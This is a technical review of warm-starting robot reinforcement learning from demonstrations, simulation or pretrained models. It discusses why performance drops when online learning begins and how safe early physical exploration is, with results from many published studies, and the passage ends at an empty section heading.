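- **Ensembles.** Five actors and five critics evaluate each plan, and the planner subtracts ten times the standard deviation of their estimates from the mean.

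The arm acts 12.5 times a second, so 100,000 steps take about 2.2 hours. Training on the real arm used about two hours of data or less, so the cloned policy was still choosing some of the actions at the end.

In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues counted a violation whenever the arm exceeded its torque limits or pressed with more than 100 newtons. MoDem's violations rose sharply as soon as the planner took over, while MoDem-V2 generally committed far fewer and learned about as fast or faster. They also added the changes to MoDem one at a time. The gradual handover, which includes policy centring, was generally safer than the ensembles but usually learned more slowly. In a task of lifting a container out of a bin, centring alone and ensembles alone each increased violations. Only the full combination worked well there, so adopting just one of the changes would be risky.

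Penalising torque in the reward did not replace these measures. The researchers tried penalties across three orders of magnitude, but the initial burst of force remained because the robot can learn from a penalty only after it has pushed too hard.

On hardware, MoDem-V2 started from ten demonstrations per task. People recorded the pushing demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset, and a hand-written program generated the demonstrations for lifting the container and for turning a bottle upright in a robot hand. The final system clearly beat the cloned policy on all four tasks, but the comparison uses the best policy from any point in training, so it somewhat overstates the result. The violation counts come from simulation, because the original MoDem faulted too often for a full test on the arm.

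### Real robots that learned without demonstrations

Seed data are not always necessary. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained four real robots with a world model, without demonstrations or a simulator. The method trains an actor on 16-step trajectories predicted by the world model while the robot keeps moving and collecting data.

A four-legged robot using a learned model and no seed data started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after an hour. A standard off-policy learner without a model learned to roll over in the same time but never stood up. The model therefore made a large difference, though the published learning curve covers a single run.

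Several features of the set-up made this exploration tolerable. The robot started on the floor, so it could not fall until it had learned to stand. Its actions were target joint angles that a built-in controller carried out, and a filter removed rapid changes in the commands to protect the motors. The reward had five parts, for being upright, for hip, shoulder and knee positions, and for walking speed, so the robot could earn some reward long before it took a step. People moved it back when it reached the edge of the training area.

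One of the robot arms had to move balls between two bins, with rewards only for grasping and releasing them. Twice a second, it chose from a set of small fixed movements. It could move up and down only while holding a ball, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. Wu and colleagues had built some of the knowledge that demonstrations would otherwise supply into these rules. Even so, the arm took two hours to begin improving and eight hours to reach 2.5 balls per minute. The approach works for moving balls between bins, but it is hard to imagine equivalent rules for racing a car or turning a bottle in a hand.

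### Improving a pretrained model in 20 trials

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, tested how much a model trained on existing robot data could improve in at most 20 real trials. Their planner scores a sequence of h actions as

Σ γᵗ(r_t − λu_t) + γʰ(Q_h − λu_h), summed over t = 0, …, h − 1

Here r_t is the predicted reward and Q_h is the critic's estimate at the end of the plan. The uncertainty u_t is the standard deviation of several critics' estimates. As new data arrive, their estimates differ less, so the penalty shrinks even though λ stays fixed.

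The program also trains the critic without evaluating it on actions that nobody tried. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), where V estimates the value of the better actions recorded in similar states. To fit V, the program penalises underestimates more than overestimates, for example nine times as heavily, so V settles near the top of the recorded values. Each training batch is half old data and half new.

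The table gives success rates on a real arm before practice and after 20 trials, averaged over two training runs.

| Task | No earlier data | Pretrained model without these safeguards | Feng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 0% → 0% | 50% → 78% | 72% → 89% |
| Pick up an object | 0% → 0% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 50% |
| Kitchen task | 0% → 0% | 0% → 61% | 11% → 78% |

With so few trials, the earlier data were indispensable. The safeguards helped as well, though two runs leave the size of their effect uncertain.

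The model also adapted to some changes in the scene. When the researchers added distracting objects to the picking task, success rose from 22% to 67% in 20 trials. When they changed the object's colour, success stayed at zero. The kitchen task with a distracting object also started at zero but reached 67%, so starting at zero does not explain this failure.

### Planning with motions learned from play

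A person can supply the planner's candidate motions without demonstrating any task. *PlayPolicy* clones a policy from human play, then uses it both to collect hours of data for training a world model and to propose motions to the planner. To turn a cube in a robot hand to a requested orientation, the play policy proposes 1,024 short motions, the model predicts where each would leave the cube, and the hand carries out the first part of the best one before planning again. Because every candidate resembles human play, the planner is less likely to choose a motion that looks good only because of the model's errors. Policy centring in MoDem-V2 has a similar effect.

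On the real hand, the play policy alone brought the cube within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the goal in 20.9% of trials, and adding planning raised this to 68.6%. Turning the cube randomly at the same average speed succeeded in 6.3%. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers treat the hardware figures as provisional because they had not yet fixed the test protocol, but the gain from planning is large. The model does not learn from the planned motions afterwards, so the published system goes through the loop only once.

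### When a model is the better use of a small dataset

*PlayPolicy* also offers a rare comparison, in simulation, of imitation and planning on the same 701,000 transitions. A policy trained to imitate the motions, each relabelled with the orientation it happened to reach, came within 0.4 radians of the goal in 25.8% of trials. Planning with the play policy and the world model did so in 72.7%. Playful data contain few direct routes to any given orientation but many short motions that a planner can combine.

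A learned model is therefore attractive when the goal will vary, when the recordings are varied but not expert, or when the task will differ from the recorded one, as it did for the quadrotor. A compact state and a cost function that someone can write down also help, as they did for the rally car. The evidence that small datasets are enough is strongest in such cases.

For a single fixed task, the advantage may be temporary. *Real-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pavlichenko and Behnke, 2022) used 20 minutes of recordings of a real arm following random paths under its factory controller. A model was fitted to the recordings, and a policy was trained inside it to correct the controller's commands. On the real arm, this policy was more accurate than the factory controller from the start and twice as accurate after 18 minutes. But after nearly two hours, a policy that started from random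 weights was about as good. Strict limits on the corrections made the random start acceptable. The reward measured tracking error at every step, so neither learner had to search for a reward.

A few successful demonstrations of a contact-rich task are often more useful for training a policy than a world model. They show what to do, but little of what happens when the gripper slips or presses too hard. MoDem-V2 first used its ten demonstrations to train a cloned policy. That policy then collected at least 5,000 more steps, almost seven minutes of motion, before planning began. Similarly, *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) trains a world model in simulation, then uses a small set of successful real trajectories to adjust only the policy and the network that encodes the positions of the robot and the object.

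A learned model can also limit a robot's final performance. Nagabandi and colleagues' simulated one-legged hopper quickly learned to make two or three hops, then stopped improving because its short plans could not keep it upright for longer. The researchers trained a policy to copy the planner, then improved the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across four simulated robots, this method reached high performance with a fifth to a third of the data that ordinary reinforcement learning needed from a random start.

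## Why can performance fall when online learning begins?

Smart and Kaelbling's robot steered worse just after its learned policy took over from the guide controller, then improved. Deep reinforcement learners often show the same drop, and some never recover. Performance can drop even when the starting policy is good, because training changes the actor to increase the critic's value estimates, which are often wrong just after the handover.

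Suppose the parking car starts with a policy that brakes a metre from the goal, giving a return of 5. Holding the throttle open there would give a return of 1, but the critic has no data on that action and estimates its return at 6.

1. The policy drives the first episode, and the car still parks fairly well.
2. The program updates the actor, which moves towards the action with the higher estimate. The car starts to brake later.
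3. In the next episode the car overshoots and reaches positions and speeds that the buffer doesn't cover.
4. The critic learns that late braking was a mistake. But its estimates for the new positions are extrapolations too, and the actor now follows the highest of those.
5. The following episode is worse again, so the new data contain fewer good parkings to learn from.

As and colleagues call this process the "downward spiral". They reproduced it with a simulated race car whose physics differed mildly from those it had trained on. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method, the critic's overestimates became widespread as the driving got worse. When they slowed the actor's learning, most of the critic's errors stayed near zero and performance was stable.

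Each overshoot corrects the critic a little. The outcome depends on how wrong the critic is at the handover and how fast it improves relative to how fast the actor changes.

### An untrained critic

Behaviour cloning produces an actor but no critic, so a learner that starts from a cloned policy often has a critic with random weights. The resulting drop in performance was one motive for Jump-Start RL. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) reports that an actor's performance in a simulated maze never recovered.

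Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain in *XQCfD* that a cloned policy does not maximise a random critic's value estimates, so training replaces it with a policy that does. They therefore train the critic on the demonstrations before online learning begins. They also penalise departures from the cloned policy, much as Xu and colleagues did with departures from a pretrained model's proposals, so that a small error in Q is not enough to pull the actor away from the demonstrated behaviour.

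In states that the demonstrations never reached, an ordinary network's output is arbitrary, and the penalty would tie the actor to it. Palenicek and colleagues designed their network to output nearly random actions in such states, which leaves the actor free to explore. This worked well on simulated manipulation tasks, but random actions in unfamiliar states could be dangerous on a physical robot.

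The critic may not need much training before the handover. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained only an actor, by imitation, then trained a new critic on the same data for a warm-up of 0.5% of the total training steps. Across eight groups of simulated tasks, this generally matched or beat learners that started with a critic from long offline training. A long-trained critic can therefore be worse than a fresh one that has had some training on the seed data.

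### A critic that is too pessimistic

One reason is that offline methods often make the critic pessimistic on purpose. An offline learner can't try an action to see whether its estimate is right, so it is safer to assume that unfamiliar actions are bad. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by adding a penalty to the critic's usual squared error:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

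Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours but the data don't contain. It can lower them far below any return the robot could get.

Suppose the car's usual braking leads to a return of 5, but a pessimistic critic estimates it at 1. During exploration the car brakes badly and gets a return of 2. The critic learns this value while its estimate for the usual braking is still 1, so the actor switches to bad braking. The policy gets worse even though no estimate is above its true value, because the actor's choice depends only on how the critic ranks the actions, and that ranking is wrong.

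Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *Cal-QL* and proposed to limit the pessimism. They call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if

average of Q(s, a) over the learner's actions ≥ V^μ(s)

for every state s in the data. Here V^μ(s) is the true expected return when μ acts from s onwards. The reference is usually the guide controller that recorded the data, so V^μ(s) is easy to estimate: the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed s in the log.

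Cal-QL changes one term of the CQL penalty, replacing Q(s, a) for the policy's actions with

max{Q(s, a), V^μ(s)}

If the estimate is below V^μ(s), lowering it further doesn't reduce the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down. Suppose the guide controller's return in the braking example is 4. A calibrated critic then estimates the policy's usual braking at 4 or more, so the bad attempt worth 2 no longer looks better. With neural networks, the method can't guarantee this in every state.

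Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 simulated tasks, scored out of 100. Online learning raised CQL's average from 42 to 71 and Cal-QL's from 44 to 90. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Both methods kept training on the old data during online learning.

Calibration helped most with narrow data. In one test, the data came from a script that always drove a simulated four-legged robot through a maze from the same start to the same goal. CQL's performance dropped when online learning began and never recovered, whereas Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied data from the same maze, the two methods performed about equally well. Recordings from a single guide controller on a robot are usually closer to the narrow data.

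### A critic trained under different dynamics

A critic trained on millions of simulated transitions may be accurate in the simulator, but the correct estimates are different on the real robot. If the simulated car stops a metre after braking and the real one slides past the goal, the critic's estimate is wrong even for a familiar action in a familiar state. More training in the simulator would not correct it.

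Some of what the critic learned can still be right. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a pendulum with friction that the simulator leaves out. The real motor needs a different torque to reach the same next position, so the simulator is wrong about actions, but it can still be right about which positions are better. The simulation-guided method therefore freezes the value function V_sim, which scores states instead of actions, and changes the reward to

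r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

The robot now earns reward for moving to states that the simulator ranks higher. It looks only one to four steps ahead, so it mainly has to learn how to reach the next good state.

On a real arm, this method reached 100% success at hammering a nail and pushing objects within an hour, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning from the same simulator learned more slowly, and its performance sometimes dropped sharply. The method depends on the simulator's ranking, so it would fail if the robot could not carry out the motions the simulator ranks highest.

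### How fast the critic must learn

As and colleagues kept ordinary off-policy learning and studied what makes the switch to online learning stable. They analysed an algorithm that repeats a cycle of M critic updates followed by one actor update.

The critic's error e is the distance between its current parameters and the parameters that best fit the current buffer and actor. New robot data move this best fit by changing the buffer. Actor updates also move it, because the critic's target r + γQ(s′, a′) contains the actor's next action a′. Each critic update then leaves at most a fraction q of the distance, where q is less than 1, so at most q^M × e remains after M critic updates.

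The actor update that follows differs from the one a fully fitted critic would have produced by at most

β × C × q^M × e

where β is the actor's learning rate and C measures how strongly the actor's update depends on the critic's parameters. If q = 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error to distort the actor, while 20 critic updates leave about 12%.

The difference grows over many cycles because each actor update moves the best fit again. Suppose every actor update adds one unit to e in the same direction. The error remaining before the next actor update then levels off at 9 units with M = 1 and at about 0.14 with M = 20.

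Reducing the actor's learning rate β also helps, because smaller updates change the robot's behaviour less and so leave the critic with less change to adjust to. It doesn't make the updates more accurate, since it shrinks their useful and distorted parts equally.

The analysis is limited because it uses linear approximations that hold only near the best fit, and because nobody knows q in advance on a real robot. Even a critic that fits the buffer as well as possible can be wrong. If the buffer contains no late braking, then 20 or even 1,000 updates on it will not teach the critic what late braking does, so the contents of the buffer matter as well as the number of updates.

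### Tests on three robots

As and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 100 training runs on physical robots. A Franka arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using greyscale camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a race car had to park.

The initial policies came from simulation, not from demonstrations. Each worked in the simulator but did worse on the robot. The arm approached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its goal. The walking policy was less stable, partly because As and colleagues had trained it on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement.

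They changed one ingredient at a time and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

In the first trial, the learner used only that trial's transitions. Later trials also loaded the transitions from earlier ones. At first, half of each training batch came from the old data, as in RLPD, and this share gradually fell to zero. On all three robots, learning became faster and more robust as old data accumulated. This result supports keeping real robot data from earlier learning runs, but the trials didn't test demonstrations or simulated data.

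In a separate test, As and colleagues loaded the buffer of simulated data that had trained the initial policy and phased it out over five episodes. This also made learning faster and more stable, even without a warm-up on the robot.

The simulation-trained policy warm-started the buffer by controlling the robot before the first update. It collected 5,000 transitions each on the arm and the Go1, and 1,250 on the car. Without this step, performance dropped clearly on the Go1 and the car. The arm learned well either way, so the step is not always necessary.

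The stable version delayed actor updates, making one for every 20 critic updates, with an actor learning rate of 0.00001. With 1,250 critic updates after each episode, the actor changed only 62 times. The comparison version updated the actor after every critic update and used the same learning rate for the actor and critic. It failed to improve on any of the three robots. Both versions started with the same warm-started buffer, so filling the buffer was not enough to prevent instability.

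The last experiment changed the delay and the learning rate together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In simulation, As and colleagues also tried one, five, ten and 20 critic updates per actor update, after changing the physics the policy had trained on. For example, they reduced the ground friction for two walking robots and replaced the arm's cube with a soft ball. Longer delays made learning much more stable. TD3, another standard method, normally makes two critic updates per actor update, and a delay that short could still lead to large drops in performance.

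With all the stability measures in place, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets and data transfer, so the measures didn't make learning impractically slow.

This evidence is indirect for a robot that starts from demonstrations, because the hardware tests covered only policies from a simulator. Demonstrations recorded on the same robot have the right physics, so the critic's errors come mainly from states and actions missing from the data. The formula applies whether an error comes from wrong physics or missing data.

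### Replacing the old data with a short run of the policy

The warm-started buffer comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens when a learner discards its old data as online learning begins. In a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate fell and then recovered, but barely rose above its starting level.

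Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, a drop in performance that the learner may recover from, from forgetting, which destroys so much of the initial skill that recovery becomes nearly impossible. Some unlearning may be unavoidable when a tiny change in action can turn success into failure, so the aim is to prevent forgetting.

They also describe a downward spiral that starts with estimates that are too low. When the robot reaches an unfamiliar state s′, a pessimistic critic assigns a very low value to Q(s′, a′). That value enters the target for the previous transition, so the low estimate spreads to states the robot visits. If the learner keeps adding a pessimistic penalty while it has only a few new episodes, the estimates fall further. The actor gets worse before they recover.

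Their method, WSRL (warm-start RL), works as follows:

1. An offline method, usually Cal-QL, trains an actor and a critic on the old data.
2. The program discards the old data. The actor then controls the robot for 5,000 steps without any updates, and the transitions fill a new buffer.
3. An ordinary online learner, with no deliberate pessimism, continues from the pretrained actor and critic. It makes four updates per step and uses ten critics with layer normalisation.

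In simulation, performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. Without the 5,000 warm-up steps, results were worse or varied much more between runs. Filling the buffer with 5,000 old transitions instead also gave worse results, so the benefit comes from data on the states that the current policy visits.

Loading the pretrained actor was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks, while loading the critic helped mainly in the maze tasks, where the old data covered many more situations.

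Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real Franka arm that had to insert a plastic block into a frame. The old data were 17,000 transitions of mixed quality from an earlier reinforcement learning run. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, which had the same data in its buffer but no pretrained policy, succeeded in none after 50 minutes.

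This difference is large, but it is weak evidence about whether to keep the old data, because SERL also lacked WSRL's pretraining. SERL had learned other insertion tasks in about 20 minutes when its seed data were successful demonstrations. The experiment mainly shows that pretraining can make mediocre data useful.

### When to keep the seed data

The two groups seem to disagree about whether to keep old data. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, WSRL learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data, and usually performed better in the end. As and colleagues found that keeping old data made learning faster and more stable. The results probably differ because the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared with WSRL sampled old data throughout training, often with a pessimistic penalty, whereas As and colleagues phased it out. Old data can steady the critic in the first episodes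 but hold back learning later.

Discarding the data makes sense when the dataset is very large, when privacy or licensing rules prevent its use, or when only the trained networks are available. The pretrained policy must then be good enough to control the robot for several minutes without damaging it. With a sparse reward, it should also succeed fairly often, because a policy that succeeds in one attempt out of 50 could fill the warm-up buffer without earning a reward.

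When a robot starts from a person's demonstrations, there is usually little reason to discard them. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps take up little storage, reflect the robot's real physics and contain rewards that the robot may not yet be able to earn by itself. Simulated data are useful for the first few episodes, but real data should then replace them because the simulated physics are wrong.

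*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines a warm-up with retained demonstrations. It pretrains vision-language-action models with Cal-QL on expert demonstrations, then adds a small set of the policy's own attempts before online learning. During online learning, half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and successful attempts. On six tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 48% before online learning to 98% afterwards, without human corrections.

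Zhang and colleagues tested the warm-up separately only in simulation. Without it, performance fell as soon as online learning began, and a cube-stacking task took 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success. This experiment is closer to the demonstration case than the tests by As and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much the warm-up contributed on the real arm.

### When a better critic is not enough

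Discarding the seed data can also damage the actor directly if it is still learning by copying actions from the buffer. Copying keeps the actor close to the demonstrations while they are in the buffer, but once they are gone, it copies the robot's own recent actions, including its mistakes. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found that this caused a collapse in simulation, even when the copying term was made ten times weaker.

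The proposed remedy is to freeze the cloned policy once the data are no longer available. In one version, the frozen policy proposes several actions and a critic, which keeps learning, picks one. On two simulated tasks, final success rates were 85% and 71% when copying stopped immediately, compared with 40% and 19% when it never stopped. A warm-up of 25,000 transitions prevented the worst collapse, but the copying version still performed much worse. The same failure occurred with 300 human demonstrations from six operators.

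Freezing worked only when the cloned policy could represent several good actions in the same state. If people sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that can represent only one typical action may aim for the middle, where the obstacle is. With such a policy, performance collapsed even after the copying stopped.

In other simulations, performance dropped on some tasks despite a warm-up. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) gave several offline-trained learners 5,000 warm-up transitions and drew half of every batch from the old data. In a further test on two tasks, they enlarged the old dataset until it was sufficient for learning an optimal policy, but online learning still quickly ruined the pretrained networks.

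de Lara and Shkurti suggest that the problem lies partly in where offline training leaves the networks' parameters. They measured performance along a straight line between the parameters before and after online learning. On tasks with an initial drop, performance was good at both ends and poor in between, so gradual training may have to pass through a bad region. Their own method shapes the critic during offline training so that its preferences among actions resemble those an online learner would reach. It avoided the drop on all six tasks they tried. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because real training need not follow a straight line.

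*OGPO* (2026) also reports, though only anecdotally, that frequent updates, old data and pessimistic critics did not remove the drop. Its remedy is to change the policy only when all the critics agree on whether an action is better or worse than average. Errors that raise or lower every estimate equally have no effect on this test, since they don't change the ranking.

The duration of a performance drop matters more on a robot than in a simulator. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a median recovery time of 12,000 steps over 24 simulated runs, and 38,000 steps for the slowest. A robot arm running at 10 hertz would take 20 minutes to complete 12,000 steps and more than an hour to complete 38,000, not counting resets. The paper suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback during recovery, or delaying aggressive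 updates.

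## Why does a good start make early interaction safer, and by how much?

Poor performance and danger are different things. The parking car can miss its spot all afternoon without touching anything, while an arm can plug in a connector every time and slowly bend its pins. A warm start that speeds up learning therefore doesn't automatically protect the robot. The usual reason for expecting it to is an argument from proximity:

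1. The robot came to no harm while the guide controller recorded the seed data.
2. The learner's first actions are close to the recorded ones.
3. Small deviations from the recorded trajectories stay small.
4. Therefore, the robot's early motion is mostly safe.

The argument also holds only if there is some free space around the recorded path. Straying by 2 centimetres is harmless above an empty table, but not if the demonstrator passed 1 centimetre from a wall.

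### Did the recording avoid damage?

Demonstration data can be free of collisions even when the recording session was not. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) had an operator use a virtual-reality controller to guide a simulated arm around an obstacle to a goal. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the researchers kept it only if the gripper reached the goal without touching the obstacle or a wall. They kept 10 of 230 attempts. Some of the others probably ran out of time, but the saved data omit any collisions that occurred in the discarded attempts. On a physical arm, those collisions would have counted against the safety of collecting the seed data.

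A policy used to guide a learner can itself crash. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) used an imperfect policy to guide a learner landing a simulated spacecraft. The guide alone crashed in 54 of 300 episodes. The researchers then averaged its commands with the learner's, starting with nearly all the weight on the guide and shifting it to the learner over 300 episodes. This mixture still crashed 23 times, but that was less than half as often as the guide alone, so a learner can become safer than its guide.

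A guide policy may also have learned its skill by falling. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a pretrained recovery controller to prevent falls, and its count includes the falls from pretraining. It reports that on a simulated four-legged robot, the method halves falls compared with a standard learner if all the pretraining falls are counted against a single run, and reduces them 29-fold if 40 runs share the controller. The pretraining falls still happen, but in a simulator or a controlled rig, where they do little damage.

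A demonstration that reaches the goal may still be unsafe to copy, because a demonstrator who is concentrating on the task can miss less obvious damage. *OopsieVerse* (2026) uses a simulator that tracks damage during manipulation, and some of its demonstrations come from sessions with feedback about that damage. Policies that learned from damage information completed more tasks safely, with little loss in overall completion.

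But a log without accidents lacks information about where accidents begin. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) adds recorded collisions to the critic's training data, at a sampling ratio of only 0.015 so that the robot doesn't become too cautious. This reduced the collision rate by 5.34% compared with behaviour cloning.

### Does the learner start near the recordings?

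A policy cloned from the recordings usually starts close to the recorded behavior, and so does a residual learner whose corrections are small at first. A learner that only has the recordings in its replay buffer doesn't, because its actor still has random weights. Even with a cloned policy, a planner can start far from the recorded behavior, as MoDem's did on the real arm.

Exploration noise and further updates also move the learner's behavior away from the data. Unless something keeps it close, its similarity to the data is a reason to expect safer interaction only at the beginning of practice.

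### Do small deviations stay small?

Let d be the distance in metres between the robot and the recorded trajectory, and suppose that imperfect copying adds 1 centimetre at every step:

d′ = L·d + 0.01

The existing deviation shrinks from step to step if the factor L is below 1 and grows if L is above 1. A robot that starts exactly on the trajectory deviates as follows.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
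|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | just under 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 2.1 m |

With L = 0.9, the deviation stays below 0.1 metres however long the robot runs. The robot looks almost as good for the first ten steps with L = 1.05, so a short trial could easily fail to reveal the problem.

Better demonstrations can reduce the 1-centimetre copying error, but with L = 1.05 the error would have to fall to about half a millimetre to keep the robot within 10 centimetres for 50 steps. Lowering L to 0.9 keeps the robot within that limit even if the copying error stays at 1 centimetre. A stable low-level controller can lower L, so it matters as much as the data.

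On many robot arms, the learner chooses a target position for the gripper, and a faster control loop keeps pulling the gripper towards it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that this makes the arm incrementally stable, which roughly means that if two copies of the arm start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands, they end up moving together. A drone whose learner directly sets the thrust of each rotor lacks this stability. A small tilt makes it accelerate sideways, and the deviation grows until the policy corrects it.

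The policy also affects L, because it reacts to the deviation. If it responds to a 1-centimetre error by steering further away, L can exceed 1 even on a stable arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control, the error of a simple, smooth imitation policy grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth.

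These are worst-case results, and the same work identifies ways to reduce the error. Executing several predicted actions before observing the state again reduced it, because the policy had fewer chances to react badly. Demonstrations that vary around the ideal path also help, because they show the policy what to do when it is slightly off. This is another reason to keep an operator's small corrections in the log.

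### How long does the robot stay in familiar states?

A deviation matters most once it takes the robot somewhere the data don't cover. Suppose the risk of this is 1% at every step. The chance of staying in familiar states for 100 steps, or ten seconds at 10 hertz, is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a policy to have a 90% chance of staying within the states covered by the data for a whole episode, its risk of leaving them would have to fall to about 0.1% per step. A policy that copies the demonstrator almost perfectly at each step can therefore still leave those states in most episodes.

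Not every departure from familiar states ends in a crash. If one departure in 20 damages something, and each episode has at most one departure, then 20 episodes would include about 13 departures and carry a 47% chance of at least one damaging event. That may be much better than random exploration, but the risk is still too high to leave the robot unattended.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but on a real arm it is probably concentrated around contact. It also ignores the possibility that the robot returns to familiar states, which is more likely if the demonstrations include recoveries. Familiar states aren't always safe, though. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum) notes that modern imitation policies often fail even within the range of their training data, because they are extremely sensitive to starting conditions and small errors add up.

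More demonstrations help, but long tasks need many. According to *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), the number of demonstrations that traditional imitation needs to match an expert grows with the square of the trajectory's length, so doubling the length takes about four times as many. If the expert instead labels the states the learner visits, the requirement only doubles. Collecting those labels means letting the imperfect learner control the robot, which brings back some of the risk that the recordings were meant to remove.

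### Counting violations on a real arm

Papers on warm starts usually report success rates and training times, but few count unsafe events on hardware. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Sanctuary AI, is an exception. Its method, TIGER, trained a real Franka arm to pick up a block and to open a particular drawer, with ten demonstrations for each task.

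TIGER clones a policy from the demonstrations but never lets it control the arm. The cloned policy predicts a short sequence of actions, and the program works out where they would take the gripper. The learner then earns a small reward for moving towards that position. If the gripper's orientation already matches, its alignment with the target is

m = exp(−5 × distance in metres)

Moving from 10 to 5 centimetres away raises m from 0.61 to 0.78, for a reward of 0.17. Completing the task earns a reward of 10, so the learner gains little by following the cloned policy when it finds a better one.

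Before the arm moves, TIGER also pretrains the actor and critic on the demonstrations. It uses the pessimism of conservative Q-learning but relaxes it for actions that should bring the gripper close to the cloned policy's target. The learner therefore starts out preferring to move in roughly the right direction, without having to copy exact actions.

Asayesh and colleagues log a violation when the gripper stays outside a safety box for several consecutive steps or the controller fails. A violation ends the episode and resets the arm, but adds no penalty to the reward. The box measures 35 by 70 by 95 centimetres for block picking and 16 by 22 by 41 for the drawer, and the gripper's orientation is also limited. This definition is clear and easy to automate, but it measures danger only indirectly, because the arm can leave the box without touching anything or press too hard inside it without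 triggering a fault.

The researchers ran each method twice and plotted the mean number of resets. Their text describes the differences in words, without exact counts.

| Learner | Violations | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| TIGER with pretraining | Substantially fewer early resets than without pretraining | Behaviour stays closer to the demonstrations |
| TIGER without pretraining | More resets | More exploration |
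| IBRL | Relatively few early on | Partly that it engages with the task more slowly |
| IBRL with Cal-QL pretraining | No meaningful improvement over IBRL | Pretraining less suited to the task |
| DSRL | Few | Caution inherited from a frozen cloned policy |

IBRL can switch between the cloned policy's action and its own, while DSRL keeps a cloned policy frozen and only learns to choose the input that would normally be random.

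Comparing TIGER with and without pretraining is the most informative, because both versions had the same demonstrations, reward and safety boxes. They differed in whether the actor and critic had trained on the demonstrations before the first movement. This is direct hardware evidence that the starting policy affects early safety, though two runs can't show how large the effect is. Even the pretrained version temporarily lost some of its initial success when online learning began.

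The Cal-QL result shows that pretraining on demonstrations isn't enough by itself. Asayesh and colleagues conclude that TIGER's safety gain doesn't come from a better initial critic alone. In their simulated peg task, policies often got worse as Cal-QL pretraining continued, so the pretrained IBRL learner may not have started with a good policy. But TIGER also used a different reward and gave the learner the target position as an input, so the comparison doesn't show which part of pretraining made the arm safer.

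*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports a similar finding about learning speed. In simulated tasks, learners that started with the same pretrained policy did not achieve higher success rates when the critic was pretrained too. The paper did not test safety.

Faster learning can also make a robot safer by shortening the risky period. TIGER needed about 8,000 steps to learn block picking and 7,000 for the drawer, compared with roughly 12,000 for the other methods. Even at the same rate of accidents per step, it would have had a third fewer accidents before reaching a working policy.

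### Violations per opportunity

IBRL's low early count shows a weakness in counting violations. An arm that hovers above the table for the whole episode stays inside its safety box but doesn't learn to pick up the block.

Total violations matter for the repair bill, but to compare how carefully two policies act, we need to divide violations by the number of opportunities for a violation. Suppose two arms each practise for 20 episodes. One reaches the block in five episodes and has three violations, while the other reaches it in all 20 and has six. The first arm has half as many violations in total, but twice as many per episode in which it reached the block (0.6 compared with 0.3).

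*SafeManip* (2026) measured both success and safety violations for robot policies in kitchen tasks. It compared three ways of training one pretrained model. The success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The more capable policies were no safer overall. They lost their grip on objects less often but broke more of the rules about containers.

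*MANIGUARD* (2026), another benchmark, starts timing when the robot first engages with a task object. Otherwise, a policy that waits for half the episode before making a mistake would seem to have acted safely for longer.

### When demonstrations increase collisions

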